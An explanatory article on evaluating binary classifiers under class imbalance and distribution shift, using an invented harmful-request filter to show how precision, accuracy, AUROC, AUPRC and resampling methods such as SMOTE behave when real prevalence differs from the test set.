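# Resampled Data and Aggregate Scores: How Classifier Evaluations Mislead When the Real Population Differs

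## What a classifier's test score depends on

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, diseased and healthy tissue, or harmful and harmless requests to a chatbot. Its developers run it on a test set of cases whose true class they already know and report how often it was right. Users then read that figure as a forecast for new cases. The forecast can be badly wrong if the mix of cases in the test set differs from the mix in the population where the classifier is used. This happens often, because the cases a classifier is built to find (the positives) are usually rare. Researchers therefore gather extra positives, discard some of the negatives, or choose a summary score that counts both classes equally. There are good reasons for each of these choices, but they can also make the reported figure differ from performance in use.

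In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) observe that readers treat a reported accuracy as a property of the model, although it also depends on the test set and the decision threshold.

### A score, a threshold and four counts

Most classifiers output a score for each case, often a number between 0 and 1. The people who deploy the classifier pick a threshold, and the system flags every case that scores above it. A lower threshold produces more flags, both correct and incorrect.

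The running example is an invented filter that flags harmful requests to a language model. Its developers test it on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests. At their chosen threshold, it flags 950 of the harmful requests and 20 of the benign ones. Sorting the requests by true class and by the filter's output gives four counts, which form a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
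|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 true positives | 50 false negatives | 1,000 |
| Benign | 20 false positives | 980 true negatives | 1,000 |
| Total | 970 | 1,030 | 2,000 |

The basic measures all come from this table:

- The true positive rate (also recall, or sensitivity) is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags: 950 / 1,000 = 95%.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it flags: 20 / 1,000 = 2%. The remaining 98% is the true negative rate, or specificity.
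- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 950 / 970 = 97.9%.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right: (950 + 980) / 2,000 = 96.5%.
- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are truly positive: 1,000 / 2,000 = 50%.

The first two measures each use a single row of the table, so they do not depend on how many cases the developers put in the other row. Precision uses a column, and a column mixes the two classes. Suppose the developers had collected 2,000 benign requests instead of 1,000, and the filter had behaved exactly as before. It would have flagged 40 of them, and precision would have slipped to 950 / 990, or 96.0%, with no change in the filter at all. Accuracy would have risen slightly, to 97.0%. It is an average of the two class-wise rates, weighted by prevalence:

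accuracy = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × true negative rate

So two of the other figures in the table depend on the 50%, which the developers chose. How far precision falls at a realistic prevalence belongs in the discussion of which metrics to choose.

A classifier's test score depends on the threshold as much as on the mix of cases. Baygin and colleagues generated 2,000 synthetic test cases, 10% of them positive, and applied five thresholds to the same scores. At a threshold of 0.568, the classifier found 78% of the positives with a precision of 70%. At 0.280, it found 95%, but precision dropped to 35%. If a report omits the threshold, readers can't tell which trade-off the developers made.

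Scores presented as probabilities are calibrated if about 80% of the cases that score 0.8 turn out positive, and likewise at every other level. A classifier can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Baygin and colleagues made three sets of probabilities for 5,000 simulated cases by stretching or squeezing the same underlying scores. All three sets had an accuracy of 76.9% at a threshold of 0.5 and an AUROC (the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative) of 0.825. Only one set was calibrated. In another the probabilities were too close to 0 and 1, and in the third they were too close to the middle. Any of the three would work for someone who only needs a ranking, but telling a patient "your risk is 30%" requires the calibrated set.

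### The classifier that flags nothing

When 1% of cases are positive, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. It finds no positives, and its precision is undefined because there are no flagged cases to divide by. Baygin and colleagues compared this classifier with a working screening model on 10,000 constructed cases, 100 of them positive. The screening model found 80 of the positives and raised 495 false alarms. Its accuracy was 94.9%, so ranking the two by accuracy would place it below the classifier that never flags anything.

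In 2000 Nitesh Chawla, then a graduate student, trained a basic decision tree to pick out cancerous pixels in mammograms and got an accuracy of about 97%. *SMOTE for Learning from Imbalanced Data* (Fernández, García and colleagues, 2018), which Chawla co-wrote, recounts that he was pleased until he noticed that guessing "normal" every time would have scored 97.68%. The class counts later published in *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002), 10,923 majority examples and 260 minority ones, give the same figure. The tree was also poor at finding the calcifications, which was the task it was meant to do.

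Chawla responded with SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which adds artificial examples of the rare class to the training data. It became the standard method of its kind. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 34,000 indexed works that cite it, half of them from outside computer science. The paper also gives the usual argument for intervening in training, which is that an algorithm trained to minimise overall error can achieve a low error without learning to recognise the rare class.

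There are two complaints in the mammography example. The first is that accuracy was the wrong measure, which can be fixed by choosing a better one without changing the data. The second is that the tree missed too many calcifications, which might be fixed by rebalancing the training data or lowering the threshold. The 97.68% figure supports only the first complaint. Fernández and colleagues also point out that a false negative meant classing a cancer as healthy, whereas a false positive meant additional tests. Accuracy counts these errors as equally bad.

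### How the population in use can differ from the test

Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the data that developers built or tested a classifier on and the data it meets in use. Write x for the input and y for the true label, p for the distribution in the test and q for the distribution in use. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out four kinds according to which part of the joint distribution of x and y changes:

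| Kind of shift | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | p(x∣y) p(y) | p(x∣y) q(y) |
| Subpopulation shift | Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y) | Σ βᵢ pᵢ(x, y) |
| Covariate shift | p(x) p(y∣x) | q(x) p(y∣x) |
| Concept shift | p(x) p(y∣x) | p(x) q(y∣x) |

Label shift is a change in prevalence while the cases within each class keep the same distribution. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia detector in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show pneumonia. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. More people are ill, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August. They prove that the detector's true and false positive rates don't change under label shift, because its output depends on the patient's condition only through the X-ray. If the X-rays within each class have the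 same distribution, so do the outputs. This makes label shift the easiest kind of shift for an evaluator, who can keep the two rates from the test and replace only the prevalence.

In subpopulation shift, the shares of the data that come from different groups or sources change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of data sets for studying such problems, describes a classifier that labels land use in satellite images. It is right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, so its overall accuracy falls as the share of African images rises, even if neither continent has changed.

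In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between input and label stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must then classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the classifier has never seen a drawing. Because the inputs within each class are new, neither of the class-wise rates from the test is guaranteed to hold.

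In the last kind, concept shift, the same input now has a different right answer. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a correct translation in one region is odd in another. For the filter, concept shift would happen if the company rewrote its policy on what counts as harmful. The inputs alone may not reveal the change. If everyone agreed overnight to call cats dogs and dogs cats, the pictures would be identical, but every existing label would be wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods that estimate how common each class is, calls concept shift the hardest kind and reports no known method of this type designed to counter it.

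Label shift also changes p(y∣x), the probability of a label given an input. Lipton and colleagues use the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times and much stronger evidence during an epidemic. The definition of pneumonia is the same, and pneumonia patients cough as they did before, but they make up a larger share of the people coughing. An evaluator who sees p(y∣x) change therefore cannot conclude that the concept has changed, because a change in prevalence alone could be the cause.

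There is good reason to doubt that every change in prevalence is pure label shift. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) models an outcome that can arise through several groups of causes and varies how common each group is. The true positive rate and the true negative rate did not stay constant in any of its scenarios as prevalence changed, and they could move in either direction. In one scenario, precision stayed constant instead. These results come from a simple causal model and do not show how large the drift is in any real application, but the same mechanism could also arise in practice. If harmful requests become more common because a new trick for getting round a model's safeguards is circulating, they also differ in kind from those in the test, and the 95% may no longer hold. Evaluators therefore have to check the assumption of label shift against labelled cases from the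 new population.

### Three places where people alter the proportions

Shift can come from changes in the real population, as in the hospital in January, or from evaluators, who can alter the class proportions in the training set, in the test set or within the summary score. These three alterations cause errors that have little in common.

Changing the training set changes the classifier. If its developers drop most of the negatives, it learns from data in which positives are unrealistically common, and its predicted probabilities are distorted. Fernández and colleagues list this among the known drawbacks of undersampling. Training on an altered class mix is also common outside the literature on rare classes. Lipton and colleagues note that developers commonly train vision systems on balanced classes, though real tasks rarely have a uniform mix. A test set with the real class mix will reveal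 the distortion if someone checks calibration.

Changing the test set changes the measurement but not the classifier. The filter's precision of 97.9% is correct for a population in which half of requests are harmful. Because nothing is wrong with the filter, the remedy is to recompute precision using the real population's prevalence rather than to retrain.

The summary score is the least obvious of the three because it can mislead without any change to the data. Balanced accuracy, for instance, is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. It equals the accuracy that the classifier would have if half of all cases were positive. On the 10,000 constructed cases, it is 50% for the do-nothing rule and 87.5% for the screening model, which correctly ranks the model higher. But a reader could mistake 87.5% for the share of those cases that the model gets right, which is 94.9%,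 and the score doesn't show that most of the model's flags are false alarms.

People also make several of these changes at once without noticing. Intharah and colleagues estimate that in 37% of applications of SMOTE, people resample the whole data set before splitting it into training and test parts, which changes both the classifier and the measurement.

### What to write down before testing

An evaluator's first task is to write down the target population, the prevalence in that population and what happens to a flagged case. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026), on the design of clinical validation studies, treats the true positive rate, the true negative rate and prevalence as properties of the population in which doctors will use the test. It warns that values from development data can be optimistic.

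A label such as "patients" does not describe the population specifically enough. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company could easily get samples from patients but not from healthy older men, so it asked university students to donate blood as the healthy comparison. Although it had the right number of negatives, they came from the wrong population, and a classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet while learning little about the disease.

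How much each type of error matters depends on what happens to flagged cases. In the five-threshold exercise by Baygin and colleagues, a missed positive counted 20 times as much as a false alarm. With that weighting, the total loss per 1,000 cases was 274 units at a threshold of 0.280 and 473.5 at 0.568. If both errors count as one unit, the totals are 179 and 55.5, so the higher threshold does better. Acting on a classifier's output can also change the population. In the textbook's hypothetical example, a lender uses a model in which Oxford shoes predict repayment and sneakers predict default. Once the lender acts on these predictions, all applicants wear Oxfords, and the old test results no longer describe the applicant population.

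The filter's entry might define the population as all requests that reach the model through its public interface, counted per request and not per user. It might list the prevalence as unknown until people label a random sample, and the action as refusing flagged requests. The 2,000 test requests give no information about prevalence because the developers set the proportions themselves.

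## Choosing metrics and converting them to real prevalence

Suppose the filter's developers label a random sample of real requests and find that 1 in 1,000 is harmful. At that rate, a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, and the filter flags 950 of them. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 benign requests, which adds 19,980 false alarms. Only 4.5% of the 20,930 flags are correct, compared with 97.9% on the balanced test.

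### Precision at any prevalence

The same calculation works for any prevalence. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged request is harmful is the probability that a request is both harmful and flagged, divided by the probability that it is flagged at all. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates and π for prevalence. A share TPR × π of all requests is harmful and flagged, and a share FPR × (1 − π) is benign and flagged, so

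precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

It is sometimes easier to think in odds. Dividing correct flags by false ones gives

correct flags : false flags = (π / (1 − π)) × (TPR / FPR)

The filter's ratio of TPR to FPR is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. If half of all requests are harmful, there are 47.5 correct flags for each false one. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 999, and a flag raises them only to about 1 to 21. For most flags to be correct at that prevalence, TPR would have to be more than 999 times FPR, so even a filter that caught every harmful request would need a false positive rate below about 0.1%. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) gives a similar example with one positive per 100 negatives, where a classifier that finds every positive and flags 1% of the negatives is still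 wrong in half of its detections.

They also give a version of the formula for readers who have only a published confusion matrix. It multiplies the true positives by the real prevalence divided by the test prevalence, and the false positives by the real share of negatives divided by the test share. For the filter, this gives 950 × 0.001 / 0.5 = 1.9 true positives and 20 × 0.999 / 0.5 = 39.96 false positives. Precision is again 4.5% (1.9 / 41.86).

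Both versions, like every conversion below, assume label shift, under which the two rates stay fixed as prevalence changes. If real benign requests are harder to tell from harmful ones than the test's are, the false positive rate will be above 2% and the converted precision will be too high. You can't detect this from the formula, and explaining why the rates change requires a separate analysis by group and source.

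### Which metrics move with prevalence

*Mind your prevalence!* (2024), a paper on models that predict the properties of chemical compounds, points out that the two rates, the prevalence and the number of test cases together determine all four counts in a confusion matrix. Any metric computed from those counts can therefore be recomputed for a new prevalence without new data. For the filter, the results are:

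| Metric | Balanced test | 1 harmful in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 95% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | 97.9% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| G-mean | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.93 | 0.21 |

Accuracy rises while precision falls sharply. Nearly all requests are now benign, so accuracy approaches the true negative rate of 98%. A filter that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99.9%. Accuracy stays the same across class balances only if a classifier does equally well on both classes, a condition that readers can miss in a well-known example from *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015). The classifier in that example is right on 60% of each class, so its accuracy is 0.6 both on a balanced data set and on one with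 three negatives per positive, while its precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33.

Balanced accuracy and the G-mean (the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates) contain no prevalence term, so they are useful for comparing results from test sets with different class mixes. But they barely reflect changes in the false positive rate that matter a great deal when positives are rare. If the developers cut the filter's false positive rate from 2% to 0.1% without losing recall, balanced accuracy would rise by about one percentage point, to 97.5%, while precision at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 would rise from 4.5% to 48.7%. This insensitivity also partly explains why rebalancing the training data tends to raise the G-mean.

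F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two and falls when precision falls. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the true labels and the flags, and runs from −1 to 1. Some researchers recommend it for imbalanced data, but it also depends on prevalence. It equals TPR − FPR multiplied by a factor that is close to 1 when the share of cases flagged is close to the share that is positive. On the balanced test, 50% of requests are harmful and the filter flags 48.5%, so the factor is close to 1. When only 0.1% are harmful, the filter flags 2.1% and the factor drops to 0.22. *Mind your prevalence!* gives a synthetic example with two test sets, one 90% positive and the other 60%. The model did worse on both classes in the external set, yet its accuracy and Matthews correlation were higher there.

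Prevalence can also change which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose the developers raise the filter's threshold until it flags 700 of the 1,000 harmful test requests and 1 of the 1,000 benign ones. On the balanced test, this strict setting has an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.96 for the original setting. When only 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, the strict setting has the higher F1, at 0.52 compared with 0.09. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show the same kind of reversal for F1 and for the area under the precision-recall curve, and note that a researcher could pick the class ratio at which a favoured method scores best. They recommend plotting such metrics over a range of prevalences instead of reporting a single value.

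Many researchers still report accuracy. Brabec and Machlica cite a review in which 201 of 517 papers on imbalanced problems used it, although all of those papers' authors knew their classes were imbalanced. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences, and AUROC was the most common at the third, which covers health.

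### What a high AUROC leaves open

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Neither rate depends on the class mix, so under label shift an evaluator can estimate AUROC on a balanced test set and expect the same value in a population where 1 in 1,000 cases is positive.

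But AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and a classifier for rare positives can use only a few of them. Suppose that the scores of benign and harmful requests both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.99 then puts the two means 3.29 standard deviations apart. To flag only 0.1% of benign requests, the threshold has to sit 3.09 standard deviations above the benign mean. That is just 0.20 below the harmful mean, so the filter catches about 58% of harmful requests. Other false positive rates give:

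| False positive rate | Recall at AUROC 0.99 | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 77% |

Real scores need not follow this pattern, and two classifiers with the same AUROC can differ widely at strict thresholds. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers with an AUROC of 0.8. One ranked many positives at the very top, while the other had negatives mixed in among its highest scores. Brabec and Machlica describe network intrusion detectors, which need a false positive rate of at most 1 in 10,000, so 99.99% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis lies outside their usable range. In their illustration, the curve with the higher AUROC is worse within that range.

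Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject the conclusion that AUROC is misleading when positives are rare. They argue that it measures how well a model separates the classes and was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors. They agree that no AUROC, however high, is enough to show that a model is useful. Their case study is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC of 0.91 unchanged, but doctors who followed the reduced probabilities would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

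### Precision-recall curves and their critics

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for it with a simulation of 1,000 positives, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. At one point on the ROC curve, the classifier finds 500 positives and flags 16% of the negatives. That produces 160 false positives in the balanced data, for a precision of 76%, and 1,600 in the imbalanced data, for a precision of 24%. The two datasets have identical ROC curves but visibly different precision-recall curves.

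They then re-examined five programs used to find genes for microRNAs, short RNA molecules that help regulate other genes. One test set, from a worm genome, had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, and the highest AUPRC, 0.106. Random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.008, the prevalence of positives in the test set. Every program beat chance, but most of the candidates a biologist checked from any of them would be false, which is hard to tell from AUROC values between 0.7 and 0.9.

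Over time, this kind of evidence turned into a general rule that AUPRC is the better metric for imbalanced classes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that rule. They set a threshold t at the score of each positive case in turn and average over those thresholds:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases flagged at t]

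The extra denominator is small at high thresholds, where the classifier flags few cases, so false positives there count for more. Swapping a positive with the negative ranked immediately above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. Whether that is desirable depends on how people will use the scores. A chemist who can test only the most promising molecules cares mostly about the top. In early cancer screening, the patients at risk of being missed are lower down, and McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC there even though cancer is rare.

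Their other objection is that AUPRC can favour groups with higher prevalence. In simulated data with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPRC favoured the group with more positives. In the more realistic of two versions of the experiment, it also worsened the ranking within the other group. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups. The evidence from four real data sets was weaker, with mixed results where prevalence differed little between groups and a clearer bias as the difference grew. The theorem supporting this objection also assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated for the low-prevalence group.

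McDermott and colleagues used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced classes. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim. The source these papers cited most often says that the precision-recall curve can be more informative, but it doesn't recommend the area under it.

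That distinction settles part of the dispute. Saito and Rehmsmeier are most convincing about the curve, where a reader can look up precision at a given recall. McDermott and colleagues mainly criticise using the area to choose between models. For the filter, errors at the top of the ranking matter most because its developers can tolerate few false alarms, and this favours AUPRC over AUROC as a single number. But a precision-recall curve drawn from the balanced test is as misleading as the 97.9%. The developers would first have to recompute each point at the real prevalence. Even then, the area would not show how the filter performs at the threshold they choose.

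Recent guidance disagrees about F1. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures against two criteria: correct probabilities should achieve the best expected score, and the measure should either describe statistical performance alone or account properly for the costs of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both. They advise against using F1 or AUPRC in place of AUROC for medical decisions, partly because both ignore true negatives. Their core set is AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each class. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps this core set. By contrast, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for orthopaedic research, calls F1 and the Matthews correlation "particularly important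 for imbalanced datasets".

In machine learning, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still describes the precision-recall curve as often more informative for skewed data. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for imbalanced classification, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for preferring AUPRC. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC. It argues that the aim should be to cap the share of flags that are false and then maximise recall, whereas AUROC puts no limit on that share and AUPRC fixes a minimum recall instead.

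*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) also leaves out AUROC, and reports the true positive rate at false positive rates fixed in advance, between 1% and 10%. This is useful because each result gives readers both rates needed to compute precision. But the false positive limits have to suit the prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues make a related objection to setting a minimum acceptable specificity, because the tolerable value depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a false positive rate of 1% caps precision at 9% even with perfect recall, so the filter's developers would need limits of 0.1% or lower.

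### How many benign cases a test needs

At such low rates, a test of 1,000 benign requests has little to measure. Suppose that a better filter still finds 95% of harmful requests and flags none of the 1,000 benign ones. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n benign requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

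(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3 / n, known as the rule of three. With n = 1,000, a false positive rate of 0.3% remains plausible. Precision is 100% on the test but could be as low as 24% at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

To show that precision is at least 50% at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the developers would need to test about 3,150 benign requests without a false alarm. To show that it is at least 90%, they would need about 28,000. Both figures assume that recall is exactly 95%, and a single false alarm would increase them.

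If a test produces any false alarms, the relative error of its estimated false positive rate depends mainly on their number, k. A 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 / √k of the estimate in each direction. Brabec and colleagues give the example of 10,000 negatives and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which yields ten false alarms. By this approximation, the estimate could be off by about 60%. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 384 false alarms, or 384,000 benign requests at that rate.

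Brabec and colleagues prove that these relative errors limit the uncertainty in precision. Each relative error is the half-width of a rate's interval divided by its estimate. At any prevalence, the gap between the lowest and highest precision consistent with both intervals is at most the larger of the two relative errors. In their example, the true positive rate is 0.6 ± 0.06 and the false positive rate is 0.001 ± 0.0001. Both relative errors are 0.1, so the gap is at most 10 percentage points. If the false positive rate's interval widens to ± 0.0005, still small in absolute terms, the bound rises to 50 points. The actual gap reaches 31 points at a prevalence of about 1.4 in 1,000, where precision could be between 34% and 66%.

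Some evaluators discard cases until the test set matches the expected prevalence. Brabec and Machlica had advised making the test set resemble the real distribution as closely as possible, with the adjusted formula as a fallback. Two years later, Brabec and colleagues argued against making matching the goal. They had an image classifier pick out one kind of lizard, the agama, from a standard collection in which 1 image in 1,000 shows one. They estimated what its precision would be if 1 image in 100 showed an agama, first by keeping every image and applying the formula, then by randomly dropping negatives until the proportions matched. When they repeated the second method 30 times, the precision-recall curves varied considerably, even though each used 5,000 images. Dropping negatives had lost information about the false positive rate, so they recommend keeping every case and adjusting the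 metric.

### Reporting the two rates, precision and cost

An evaluator should first report the true positive rate and the false positive rate, each with a confidence interval and the counts behind it. The filter's original setting has a true positive rate of 95% (95% interval 93.5% to 96.2%) and a false positive rate of 2% (1.3% to 3.1%). The strict setting has rates of 70% (67% to 73%) and 0.1% (0.02% to 0.56%). The last interval is wide relative to its estimate because the estimate is based on a single false alarm.

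The next step is to calculate precision over a range of plausible prevalences, because the prevalence in use is an estimate and may drift. In each precision range below, the lower bound uses the least favourable ends of the two intervals and the upper bound uses the most favourable.

| Prevalence | Precision, original setting | Precision, strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 32% (24% to 43%) | 88% (55% to 98%) |
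| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% (3.0% to 6.9%) | 41% (11% to 80%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% (0.3% to 0.7%) | 7% (1% to 29%) |

Precision alone doesn't determine which setting to use, because the strict one misses 300 harmful requests in every 1,000 and the original misses 50. The last step is therefore to compute the expected cost per request:

expected cost = (cost of a miss) × π × (1 − TPR) + (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − π) × FPR

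Flores and colleagues use this formula with the two costs scaled to add up to 1, and show that ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to setting those costs equal. Van Calster and colleagues recommend comparing any model with treating everyone and treating no one. Their preferred measure, net benefit, uses the same quantities as the formula. It is the share of all patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true one. If unnecessary advanced surgery does one ninth as much harm as a correct operation does good, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman advanced surgery would score 0.43, so at that weighting ADNEX adds little, despite its AUROC of 0.91.

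Suppose a missed harmful request is as bad as 20 false alarms. On the balanced test, the filter's errors are then equivalent to 1,020 false alarms at the original setting and 6,001 at the strict setting, so the original looks much better. Over a million requests at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the totals are 20,980 for the original and 6,999 for the strict setting. With no filter the total would be 20,000, so the original setting is slightly worse than no filter. It is better than the strict setting only if a miss is as bad as at least 76 false alarms. That number falls to about 8 at a prevalence of 1 in 100 and rises to about 760 at 1 in 10,000.

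The developers can also check whether their test is large enough for this choice. The strict setting's total weighted error is about 12,200 units at the least favourable ends of its intervals, which is still lower than the original's total of about 13,700 at the most favourable ends. At that weighting and prevalence, 1,000 benign requests are enough to show that the strict setting is better, even though its precision could still be anywhere between 11% and 80%.

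## Deciding whether to rebalance the training data

Rebalancing the training data changes which cases a classifier flags mainly by moving its operating point, as lowering the threshold would. Unlike lowering the threshold, it also distorts the predicted probabilities.

### Four ways to rebalance

Suppose a training set holds 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive. Random undersampling randomly discards 9,800 of the 9,900 negatives, leaving 100 cases of each class. Random oversampling keeps every case and adds positives drawn with replacement from the original 100 until there are 9,900, so each original positive appears 99 times on average. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged but multiplies the penalty for an error on a positive during training, here by 99, so that the two classes carry equal total weight.

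SMOTE also adds positives, but it creates new ones by interpolation. For a positive case xᵢ, it finds the nearest other positives, usually five, picks one of them at random (xⱼ), and places a new case at a random point on the line between the two:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

If the two positives have feature values (2, 5) and (6, 3) and λ is 0.25, the new case lies a quarter of the way from the first to the second, at (2 + 0.25 × 4, 5 − 0.25 × 2) = (3, 4.5). The algorithm labels it positive, although a real case with those values might be negative. In *Tipping the Balance*, a re-evaluation of clinical risk models, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) warn that interpolating between categories or laboratory values can produce a patient who could not exist.

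Researchers have published dozens of SMOTE variants that start from different positives, choose neighbours differently or place the new case elsewhere. Intharah and colleagues compared nine simple variants with SMOTE on 42 prediction tasks, using random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. No variant's median AUROC or AUPRC differed from SMOTE's by more than 0.002, so which variant you choose matters much less than whether you resample.

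### What undersampling does to probabilities

Take all the cases that share the same input values, and let p be the share of them that are positive. Undersampling keeps every positive and a random share β of the negatives. That leaves β(1 − p) negatives for every p positives, so the model learns

p_s = p / (p + β(1 − p))

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = βp_s / (βp_s + 1 − p_s)

At a prevalence of 1%, there are 99 negatives per positive, so balancing the classes means keeping 1 negative in 99 (β = 1/99).

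| Probability the balanced model states | Real probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 50% |

The model's odds are the real odds divided by β, or multiplied by 99 here. The order of the cases stays the same, so a model that learned p_s perfectly would have the same AUROC as one that learned p perfectly. In practice, though, the undersampled model has far fewer cases to learn from.

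Piccininni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance*, work out how random undersampling and oversampling each change the probabilities that a model aims at, and propose a correction for models that developers have already trained on balanced data. Class weighting has the same effect in principle. Suppose the training algorithm minimises log loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, and gives positives a weight w. For cases with real probability p, the prediction q that minimises

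−wp log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

is wp / (wp + 1 − p), which is p_s with w = 1/β. So a developer who has changed no data can still end up with inflated probabilities. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model with a weight of 124/125 for people who died and 1/125 for everyone else. If the model fitted that weighted loss well, a stated risk of 50% would mean a real risk of 0.8%. The review notes that the effect shows in the model's published calibration curves.

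By the same formula, a prediction of 50% from a model trained on fully balanced data always corresponds to a real probability equal to the prevalence. With a threshold of 0.5, that model should therefore in principle flag the same cases as a model trained on the natural data with its threshold set to the prevalence, which is 1% in this example.

That 1% threshold is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, because flagging a case with probability p is worthwhile when p times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. For the filter, with 1 harmful request in 1,000, full balancing and a threshold of 0.5 would treat a miss as 999 times as bad. If its developers think a miss is 20 times as bad, they should flag requests whose real probability of being harmful is above 1/21, or 4.8%, which corresponds to a probability of 98% from the balanced model.

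### Why a rebalanced model looks better

Intharah and colleagues found that 41 of the 71 empirical studies they audited report the G-mean, more than any other measure. They use a simple case to explain why resampling does so well on it. Suppose the scores of both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for negatives and d for positives. At a threshold t, the true negative rate is Φ(t) and the true positive rate is Φ(d − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their product is symmetric around t = d/2 and peaks there, so the G-mean is highest midway between the two means.

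A model trained on balanced data flags a case when its score is more typical of positives than of negatives, and with equal spreads the switch happens at that same midpoint. A model trained at prevalence π needs stronger evidence before it states 50%. Its switch happens at d/2 + ln((1 − π)/π)/d. With the means two standard deviations apart and a prevalence of 1%, the two models compare as follows:

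| | Natural training data, threshold 0.5 | Balanced training data, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 9.7% | 84.1% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 15.9% |
| G-mean | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 67% | 5% |

The G-mean almost triples, although both models rank cases identically. Lowering the first model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 would reproduce the second column without retraining. Which column is better depends on how serious each type of error is, which the G-mean does not measure.

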